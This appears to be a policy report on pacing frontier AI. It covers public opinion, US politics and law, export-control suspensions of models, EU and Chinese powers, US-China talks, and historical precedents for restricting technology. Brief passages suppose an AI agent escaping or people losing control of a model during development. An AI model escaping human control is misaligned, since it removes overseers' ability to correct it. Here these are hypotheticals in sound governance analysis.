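About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Only about half gave the same weight to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competition with China.

People can call everything important, so these answers don't show which concern they would put first. In a poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents had to choose their biggest worry. Higher electricity costs came first with 29%, followed by blackouts with 24% and job losses with 21%, leaving about a quarter for everything else.

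A Fox News survey of registered voters comes closest to measuring what people would give up for caution. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred to move fast and stay ahead of countries like China. The argument about China evidently persuades fewer voters than politicians assume. But the question included no drawback to caution other than the risk of falling behind.

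Voters also doubt that the government can regulate AI properly. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% said it had done too little to regulate AI, yet 63% of voters in a Fox News poll lacked faith in its ability to do so properly (Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*). About four in ten of AP-NORC's respondents trusted neither party on the issue. A politician reading these results will see demand for action, but little agreement on what to do and little reward for any particular plan.

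### The employees' letter

In "Pacing the Frontier," published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 staff of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They didn't call for an immediate slowdown, propose a law, or specify a date or level of capability at which pacing should begin.

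Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes a rough count that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, and that OpenAI helped shape the wording.

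The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports early objections to the letter. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote of the signatories' companies that "they could just stop." A fair reply, at least for a long pause, is that a company stopping alone would put itself at a disadvantage. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait for American developers. That is a better objection to a national slowdown than to the international tools the signatories request. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, thought the letter played down the danger.

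The letter attracted so many senior signatories partly because its request was modest. For the same reason, the US government could grant the whole request by funding research and talking to other governments, without slowing any training runs.

### Obstacles in Washington

In public, Trump has consistently opposed controls on superintelligence. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it."

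His administration's main answer to safety concerns has been the White House Accord of September 2026. Pointer describes it as a voluntary agreement with major AI companies that calls for internal and external reviews. Because it is voluntary, it gives no official the power to stop a training run after a bad review.

The federal government has spent much of its effort on a different dispute, over whether federal policy should override state AI laws, known as preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some broadband funds from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous.

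The White House published a legislative framework in March, and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on when federal rules displace state ones. Neither is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, but they can still have an effect. Colorado faced lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department over its 2024 AI law and replaced it with a weaker one in May before any court had ruled.

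The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The original version would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects to a provision that would override state law for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

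On 19 November, Trahan proposed instead that the federal rules be a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. That would bring the core feedback loop into federal law for the first time, though only by requiring that it be reported and inspected. Obernolte has not signed on.

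### Money and the November elections

AI companies and their investors funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the midterm elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares spending by the two main networks. Public First, which Anthropic and Amodei help to fund, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter rules. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, although OpenAI had endorsed the employees' letter. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million in September.

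Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won (85%), as did ten of Public First's 17 (59%). These rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its clearest success came in June, when it spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary. Public First had spent $15 million to support him. An ambitious legislator could conclude from that race that writing an AI law attracts well-funded opponents.

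In the November elections, however, the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency money lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice (Daily Caller News Foundation, *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*).

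The result cannot be read as a vote on AI policy. Cryptocurrency groups supplied about two-thirds of the $250 million in White's headline. The president's party usually loses midterms, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* describes voters angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump keeps his veto for two more years. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a bill he opposed would need at least 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate, if every Democrat supported it and everyone voted. Senate Democrats would need four Republican votes even to end a filibuster.

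Those numbers make a broad halt very unlikely before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind. Audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers have a better chance. Members of both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, and more than two dozen representatives have joined. A few want much more, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative who has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her party's incoming committee leaders are reportedly resisting a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

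### How the administration stopped two models

The same administration that rejects general rules has acted quickly against particular models. In the two months before the employees' letter, it restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full rollout and divide access into restricted tiers.

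Export controls let the government require a licence before a technology reaches foreigners, so officials could act without a new vote in Congress. A company that can't reliably separate foreign users from American ones may have to switch a model off for everyone, which is one possible reason Anthropic's suspension was total.

Nolan describes the administration's approach as having few rules and little transparency, and gives no reason for the return of access. Without a published standard, other developers can't tell what would trigger a suspension or what evidence would end one. The episode is good evidence that Washington can interrupt a leading company's business within weeks, but weaker evidence that it could run a predictable system for pacing AI development.

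A suspension of this kind could also speed up the core loop while slowing the economic one. It keeps customers from using a model, which reduces the developer's income, but it doesn't necessarily stop the developer from using that model in research. The chips that had been serving customers also become free for experiments, unless the government restricts their use too.

Officials could also use the same law to restrict research within the United States, because American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee there as an export. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, so applying the rules strictly would disrupt research as well as sales. But the restrictions would depend on researchers' nationality, which has nothing to do with whether their work is dangerous.

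### Data centres as an unplanned brake

Local opposition may have stopped more investment than any AI safety law has. At least 20 American projects were cancelled in the first quarter of 2026, and *The Economist* also counts $85 billion worth of cancelled projects over three years. That averages about $28 billion a year, a small share of the hundreds of billions the industry invests.

The effect on computing power is smaller still if developers build elsewhere. Suppose they rebuilt three-quarters of the cancelled capacity at other sites, a year late on average. That fraction is invented, and nobody has published a good estimate. About $21 billion of the $85 billion would then be lost permanently, and the rest would be delayed. Some cancelled projects may also have been speculative, with no tenant and little chance of opening.

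The effect of losing a data center site depends on whether power or chips are scarcer. If developers have more chips than they can power, losing a site leaves chips idle and slows research. If chips are scarcer, as they would be when packaging and memory plants are running at full capacity, developers install the same chips in another building, and a cancellation in Ohio could have almost no effect on total computing capacity.

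*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio, two centres of data-centre construction, used unease about data centres in their successful campaigns for governor and senator. But developers could address opposition based on electricity bills without slowing AI, by building their own power plants or paying enough to lower their neighbours' bills. If enough developers did so, this opposition would no longer slow AI, and every concern about self-improving AI would remain.

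Local opposition to data centers also doesn't distinguish between uses of AI. A county that refuses a data center doesn't know whether its chips would be used to answer a hospital's questions or to train a successor model. The developer still decides how to divide its remaining capacity between such uses.

### Powers in Europe and China

The European Union has the clearest legal power to act against a model. Under its AI Act of 2024, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order the developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

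For the invented company in the previous section, with $50 billion in revenue, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion. That is less than the $4 billion it would lose from a two-week delay, so the fine alone wouldn't make it wait. Exclusion from the European market is a stronger threat, because it would cost the company $10 billion a year if Europe supplied a fifth of the company's revenue.

However, the act mainly governs models that a company offers in Europe, which leaves the gap on internal deployment described earlier.

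China's published rules have a similar gap. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment for services offered to the public that could influence opinion, but they exempt developers who don't offer their models to the public in China. The Chinese government can also pressure companies privately, so it could probably stop a domestic training run faster than the US government could, though foreigners would find it harder to confirm that it had.

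All three governments can therefore interfere with a model's release more easily than with its use in research. Regulating release makes sense for rules about fraud or censorship, but it barely affects the core feedback loop.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, before Trump met Xi Jinping. The two governments then agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, a warmer response than the *Global Times* gave to Amodei's proposal.

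Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides planned to share methods for testing AI and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Both measures would be useful with or without pacing. Shared tests would help the two countries agree on what counts as a dangerous model, and a warning channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack by the other.

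Trump and Xi announced no major breakthrough at their Shenzhen meeting on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Chinese account promises greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

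An agreement about military decisions covers how armies use AI, but neither China nor the United States has accepted any limit on training. Xi told Trump that they should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control," in the words of the state news agency Xinhua, quoted by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That statement goes beyond weapons, but it is vague enough that a government with no intention of slowing down could endorse it.

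Chip controls make the talks harder. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department moved against Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. American officials want to protect their lead while negotiating. The two aims are compatible in principle, since a country with a secure lead can slow down with less risk of being overtaken. But Chinese officials have to judge whether a US proposal for restraint is sincere while the US is cutting off their country's supply of chips.

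### What would outlast a change of government

Safety work that takes many years needs rules that last as long. A ten-year halt would span at least two American presidential elections, and possibly three. If the policy had an 80% chance of surviving each election (an invented figure), it would have a 64% chance of surviving two and a 51% chance of surviving three. China would weigh similar odds before giving up anything it couldn't quickly rebuild.

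| Measure | Who could end it | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The companies or the president | Voluntary; signed in September |
| Suspension of a model under export controls | The administration | Anthropic's ended after several weeks |
| Chip export rules | The administration, unless Congress writes them into law | Loosened in December 2025, tightened in November 2026 |
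| State AI laws | The state, Congress or a court | Colorado weakened its law; Connecticut passed a new one |
| Federal law on frontier AI | Congress, with the president or a two-thirds vote | Bill under revision |
| US-China understanding on military AI | Either leader | No written text |
| Refusal of a data centre | Local officials, for that site only | At least 20 projects cancelled in one quarter |

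The measures governments adopt fastest are also the easiest to reverse, even without an election. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May. By November the same administration was tightening its rules, after a scandal involving Nvidia and one of its large customers. House leaders of both parties now support putting chip restrictions into the yearly defence bill, which would make them harder for one president to undo.

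Personal diplomacy is the least durable of all. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge," but Trump leaves office in January 2029.

State laws have a better chance of surviving a change in Washington, because no single election can remove them all. In November the bipartisan National Governors Association asked Congress to leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children. But the governors also think Washington should handle national and international risks, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Under that division, limits on frontier training would be a federal matter, though a state could still require reports from any developer that does business there.

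A federal law would last longest, because the divisions that make it hard to pass would also make it hard to repeal. But it could become obsolete without being repealed. If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. To keep such models covered, Congress would need to let a regulator adjust the threshold.

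A hostile president could also leave the law in place but appoint people who won't enforce it. Congress could guard against that by securing the regulator's funding through fees on developers and by letting state attorneys general sue under the federal law. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that at least one would be willing to sue.

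## What earlier restrictions on technology achieved

Earlier restrictions on technology faced the same commercial pressure, foreign competition and changes of government that a law to slow AI would have to survive. Some held for half a century and others gave way within a few years. The Soviet Union broke one treaty on a huge scale the whole time it publicly supported it. Of six well-documented cases, four rested mainly on American rules and two on agreements between rival states.

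### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. The altered bacteria might make insulin, but might also spread cancer-causing genes or resistance to antibiotics. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes an early act of restraint in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, gave up a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Two years later another student from her laboratory helped to copy animal genes in bacteria, which made the hopes and fears more realistic.

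In July 1974 a committee led by Mertz's supervisor, Paul Berg, asked scientists to postpone two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance genes, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to the DNA that carries genes into bacteria. The pause lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, from lab coats and prompt disinfection to airlocks and filtered exhaust air. It kept a few experiments on hold, such as copying toxin genes. It also called for weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory, which would make the same research much safer.

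The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. According to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), the first version bound only NIH-funded researchers. Other federal agencies then imposed the guidelines on the scientists they funded, and most companies complied voluntarily. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978, including one for a total moratorium, but none reached the floor of either chamber.

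According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, NIH preferred guidelines to binding regulations for this research partly because guidelines were easier to revise. But the 1976 guidelines contained no procedure for revision, and NIH didn't add one until December 1978. It then loosened the rules repeatedly. By July 1981 it had exempted experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which scientists used in about 80% of studies, so the restrictions lasted five years for most of the research.

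Compliance depended on local safety committees and the threat of losing grants. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene with a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. According to Yi, the researcher's colleagues kept working with the results after discovering the breach, but eventually destroyed them. An observer in a neighbouring laboratory wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules." But when Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unauthorised gene treatment on patients in Israel and Italy in 1980, NIH penalised him through his grants. A funder could therefore punish scientists for work done abroad, at least if they still needed its money.

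The rules also changed the direction of research. The biotechnology company Genentech built an artificial insulin gene because the guidelines restricted natural DNA from higher organisms, and it became the first to make human insulin in bacteria. A rival team led by Walter Gilbert of Harvard had to use a maximum-containment laboratory in Britain. Scientists had few unregulated places to go because European governments were adopting their own rules. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how each government could choose between the British and American guidelines.

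LeRoy Walters, a former member of NIH's advisory committee, estimates that the whole episode set the field back by two or three years at most. He gives this estimate in the foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time. It is an insider's judgement, and nobody can observe how the research would have gone without the rules. Fredrickson complains that the Asilomar restrictions also hampered the experiments that could have shown how large the risks were.

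### Research on more dangerous viruses

In 2011 two teams, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. Scientists call this gain-of-function research because the virus acquires a new ability. Influenza researchers voluntarily stopped such work for a year from January 2012. In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples. On 17 October that year the White House announced a pause in new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily.

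Virologists were the main people who wanted to continue. They argued that the work would help them recognise dangerous natural strains and prepare vaccines. The experiments had little immediate commercial value. NIH identified 21 affected projects but exempted 10 of them over the next three years. It lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for such proposals.

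Officials checked compliance mainly by reading grant proposals, so enforcement depended heavily on what they counted as gain of function. In 2016 NIH decided that a plan by the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance to build hybrid bat coronaviruses in Wuhan fell outside the pause, but required the group to stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as much as the original virus. NIH told Congress in October 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report a relevant result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. A rule on AI research would produce similar arguments about whether an experiment improves capability, and the developer would usually know the answer before the regulator.

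Nobody has measured how much the first pause in US federal funding for gain-of-function research slowed the field. The pause did not bind foreign governments or private funders, and it left the dispute over the research largely unresolved. In May 2025, more than seven years after the pause ended, President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

### Encryption

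Until 1996 the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites these controls as a precedent for restricting AI research and says they held back the private development and use of cryptography. That overstates their strength, because Americans could always use strong encryption within the country.

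Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Software companies and banks wanted secure products they could sell and use everywhere, and privacy campaigners supported them. Companies could easily get permission to export only software with short keys, typically of 40 bits, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher used ordinary office and university computers to try enough of these values to break a message in eight days. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many values, too many for that method to work.

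US limits on exporting encryption software were hard to enforce because customs officers cannot see software cross a border. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after he released it for free in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. His supporters later printed the program's code in books, which they exported legally and scanned in Europe. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government loosened its controls on commercial encryption in 1996 and dropped most of them in January 2000.

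The controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary consumer software, but they did little to stop anyone determined to have it. They also left a weakness that lasted until at least 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers into using the old short keys that many websites still supported. The comparison applies to AI algorithms and model weights, which people can copy as easily as PGP, but much less to chips, which somebody has to manufacture and ship.

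### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the American government tested public tolerance by producing more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City in six months, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not live with them. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971. From April 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land in the United States.

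The rule needed hardly any inspectors, since people across a whole region would have heard a violation. It lasted 52 years without serious breaches. Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner, crossed the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it had to slow down before reaching the American coast. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service.

It is hard to tell how much of that failure the ban caused. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, before the ban took effect, and the aircraft burned a lot of fuel per passenger. But the ban removed the routes between New York and California, which might have supported a larger market and better designs. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (Rick Korzekwa, 2023) describes the same mechanism in nuclear power. When regulation and protest reduced the number of reactors, engineers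 had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, so reactors stayed expensive and even fewer companies ordered them.

The US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land limited speed, although the complaint was about noise. Manufacturers therefore gained nothing on those routes by designing quieter supersonic aircraft. In January 2025 Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground, and in June President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban and set a noise limit instead. A cap on training compute has a similar weakness. It restricts safe and dangerous models of the same size equally, so making a model safer does not earn a developer a higher limit.

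### Nuclear weapons

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons came while only the United States had them. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards. The authority would have had inspectors, and no country could have vetoed punishment for a violation. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union demanded that the Americans destroy their bombs first, and it was also building its own, which it tested in August 1949.

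*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. One study it reviews concludes that a country won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in a rival's technological lead. The same problem would arise if the United States asked China to freeze AI at its present level. A common ceiling somewhat above the current American level would be easier to defend as fair, though it would allow more dangerous models. The review also includes a more hopeful lesson, that a technological shock can briefly make radical proposals politically possible.

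The next serious effort covered only nuclear testing. Fallout from atmospheric tests was contaminating milk and children's teeth in many countries, including those doing the testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and within about two months set off dozens of nuclear explosions, including the largest in history. It had clearly prepared during the pause. An informal halt on AI training could end the same way, with one country using stored data, tested code and idle chips to restart before its rival.

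The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments, and in August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The negotiators left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how many inspections were needed to distinguish small explosions from earthquakes. The Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered two or three. Each side could monitor the banned tests with its own aircraft, satellites and other detectors, without inspectors on the other's territory.

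The three original signatories have kept to the ban for more than 60 years, but France and China refused to join and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty also did little to slow the arms race, because testing continued underground. About two-thirds of the more than 1,000 American nuclear tests took place after it was signed.

An AI treaty might easily repeat this outcome. If the United States and China banned only what they could already detect, they would limit very large training runs but not smaller experiments or the search for better algorithms, which are a large part of the core feedback loop. Such a treaty could still be worth having, as the test ban was for everyone exposed to fallout, but it would be unlikely to stop the underlying competition.

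### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. Its sponsors had good reasons to expect success. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because officials thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The weapons also had no commercial market, and a disease could spread back to the country that used it.

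The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and other civilian products. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials who suspected the truth couldn't prove it. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted it in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

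The deception also affected the rules on recombinant DNA. In June 1982 NIH's advisory committee considered whether its guidelines should forbid the use of recombinant DNA to make biological weapons. Johnson reports that it decided against a ban because it thought the convention's prohibition was already broad enough. But nobody could enforce the convention, and Soviet scientists were secretly trying at the time to use genetic engineering to make more dangerous microbes.

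The Biological Weapons Convention still has no provisions for verification, partly because a weapons laboratory looks much like a legitimate one. But *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that the convention has 188 member states and that no biological attack by one state on another has been documented since 1975. The norm against use has held, perhaps because the weapons are also hard to control, but the ban on development failed to stop the largest biological weapons programme ever built. This offers little reassurance about AI, because people could lose control of a model during development, before anyone chose to use it against an enemy.

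### Which restrictions lasted

| Restriction | Who wanted the work anyway | How anyone checked | How long it held | Effect on the pace | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA: a pause, then containment rules | Biologists and drug companies | Local committees and threats to funding | Seven months for the pause; about five years for most of the rules | A delay of two or three years at most, by an insider's estimate | Artificial genes; a British laboratory |
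| Gain of function: no new federal funding | Virologists | Review of grant proposals | Three years and two months | Unknown; NIH exempted 10 of 21 projects | Exempted projects; other funders remained free to pay |
| Encryption: export licences | Software companies, banks and privacy campaigners | Licensing and criminal investigations | Until 2000, with looser rules from 1996 | Probably slower adoption in consumer software | Foreign companies and the internet |
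| Supersonic civil flight over American land | Aircraft makers and some airlines | Anyone could hear a violation | 52 years before the order to repeal it | Little commercial progress, partly because of cost | Ocean routes and military aircraft |
| Nuclear tests above ground | Armed forces and weapons laboratories | Each country's own detectors | Since 1963 among the original signatories | Weapons development continued | Underground |
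| Biological weapons | The Soviet military | No inspections | In force since 1975, but the Soviet Union broke it from the start | The American programme had ended; the Soviet one grew | Secret sites, many of them apparently civilian |

The two restrictions that countries and companies obeyed longest were those on supersonic flight and above-ground nuclear tests. Outsiders could detect both activities from far away, and few organisations were capable of either. Both rules also allowed an acceptable substitute, since airlines could still fly ordinary jets and weapons laboratories could still test underground.

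Biological weapons met most of the other conditions. They had no commercial value and people everywhere feared them, yet the Soviet Union cheated for 17 years. That suggests shared fear isn't enough when a state can hide the work. Encryption was both valuable and easy to hide, so its history can't show which trait mattered more. With only six cases and at least four conditions, no comparison can fully separate the conditions' effects.

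Restrictions on recombinant DNA loosened both because evidence accumulated that ordinary experiments were safe and because the technique's commercial value became obvious. A government that loosened limits on AI would probably also cite both reassuring evidence and economic need. Outsiders would struggle to tell which had persuaded it, unless the rule had stated beforehand what evidence would justify loosening it.

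### How far AI meets the same conditions

AI meets the condition of having few producers better than most people might expect. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and even fewer make the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats this concentration as a major reason monitoring is feasible. The proposal would therefore also ban research into more efficient AI chips and into ways of making chips that nobody could track. But better algorithms would gradually let more organisations train a dangerous model, as the earlier estimates for hidden data centres showed.

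A large data centre is hard to hide, but the purpose of its computations isn't obvious from outside. AI Impacts notes that a nuclear power plant's purpose is clear early in construction, whereas a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. In this respect, large AI projects are more like Biopreparat's factories than nuclear explosions, unless inspectors can go inside or install monitoring devices.

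Restricting AI would mean giving up more commercial value than any of the earlier restrictions did. Supersonic flight had only a small and doubtful market, and the countries that stopped atmospheric nuclear tests lost no income. AI companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year and expect far more. This is a strong reason to doubt that a halt would last as long as the test ban has.

Fear of AI is unevenly shared, since most Americans think it is developing too fast but their president opposes slowing it. AI has also not yet caused a harm comparable to the fallout from nuclear tests, which everyone could measure and which plainly came from the tests.

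The legal scholar Matthijs Maas reached a similar view in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He found that countries had tended to hold back on their own when a technology required long development without profitable products along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. He judged all three features absent or weaker in AI. His judgement about public dislike now looks dated, given the polls and the campaigns against data centres, but the other two have become more accurate as AI has made more money and more companies have started developing it.

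Regulators' incentives might favour caution. AI Impacts argues that officials get blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. That helps explain why medical review boards have been reluctant to let researchers deliberately infect volunteers, even when the results could speed up a vaccine. An AI regulator would face the same incentive at home, but politicians would blame the regulator for delay if China moved ahead, which doesn't happen in most areas of medicine.

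### The cases that historians overlook

Six famous cases are a poor basis for estimating how often restraint works. They are famous because governments fought over them and left good records. In Maas's account, people also remember dangerous weapons far better if somebody built them. An abandoned project may survive only as a footnote, and later writers often assume that it could never have worked.

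Suppose governments seriously tried to restrain 40 technologies and succeeded with 20 of them. Historians would know about all 20 failures, because the technologies exist, but they might have records of only five successes. Restraint would then seem to work 20% of the time instead of 50%. (These figures are invented.)

Researchers have tried to correct for this by collecting overlooked cases. Maas lists about 160 candidates, many of which he says need much more analysis. They include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet computer network that resembled an early internet. He also counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states pursued or considered, most of which they abandoned. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa built some and later dismantled them. At most ten programmes therefore produced publicly known weapons, and 68% to 74% did not.

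But searching for cases of restraint creates the opposite bias. One of Maas's examples is the electric car, which was about as popular as the petrol car in America around 1900. He says it then declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. A simpler explanation is that batteries couldn't match petrol engines for range until recently. If a researcher found all 20 true successes in the invented example but added 20 technologies that didn't work, restraint would seem to succeed in 40 cases out of 60, or 67%. The nuclear count has a milder form of this problem, because a programme that a government only considered may never have been close to producing a bomb.

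Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, disputes the common assumption that slowing a technology would be radical and unheard of. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning. Few people have tried to create genetically modified babies, for instance, even in countries such as the United States and China, which have joined no treaty against it. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think, and that even a partial or temporary restriction can matter.

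AI Impacts, the research group Grace helped to found, has investigated three such cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and deliberate infection in vaccine trials. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists other cases, which it calls only plausible. The group estimates that cooling the planet with reflective particles could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented even small experiments.

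Korzekwa mainly questions whether any one company or government could have captured the benefits in these cases. A country that paid to cool the planet would share the gains with everyone else, whereas a company that trains a better AI model can sell it immediately. This is the strongest objection to Grace's argument, because many of her examples involve people giving up a benefit to society, which is usually less tempting than a profit.

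Others have replied that chips would accumulate during a slowdown and allow a sudden jump in AI later, which is called the "dry tinder" problem. This depends on how the slowdown is designed, since limiting chip production would prevent most of the stockpile. Another reply is that safety research lacks good ideas and people more than it lacks time. This objection has some force if the delay is short, but new researchers take years to train, so a long delay would help with the shortage of people.

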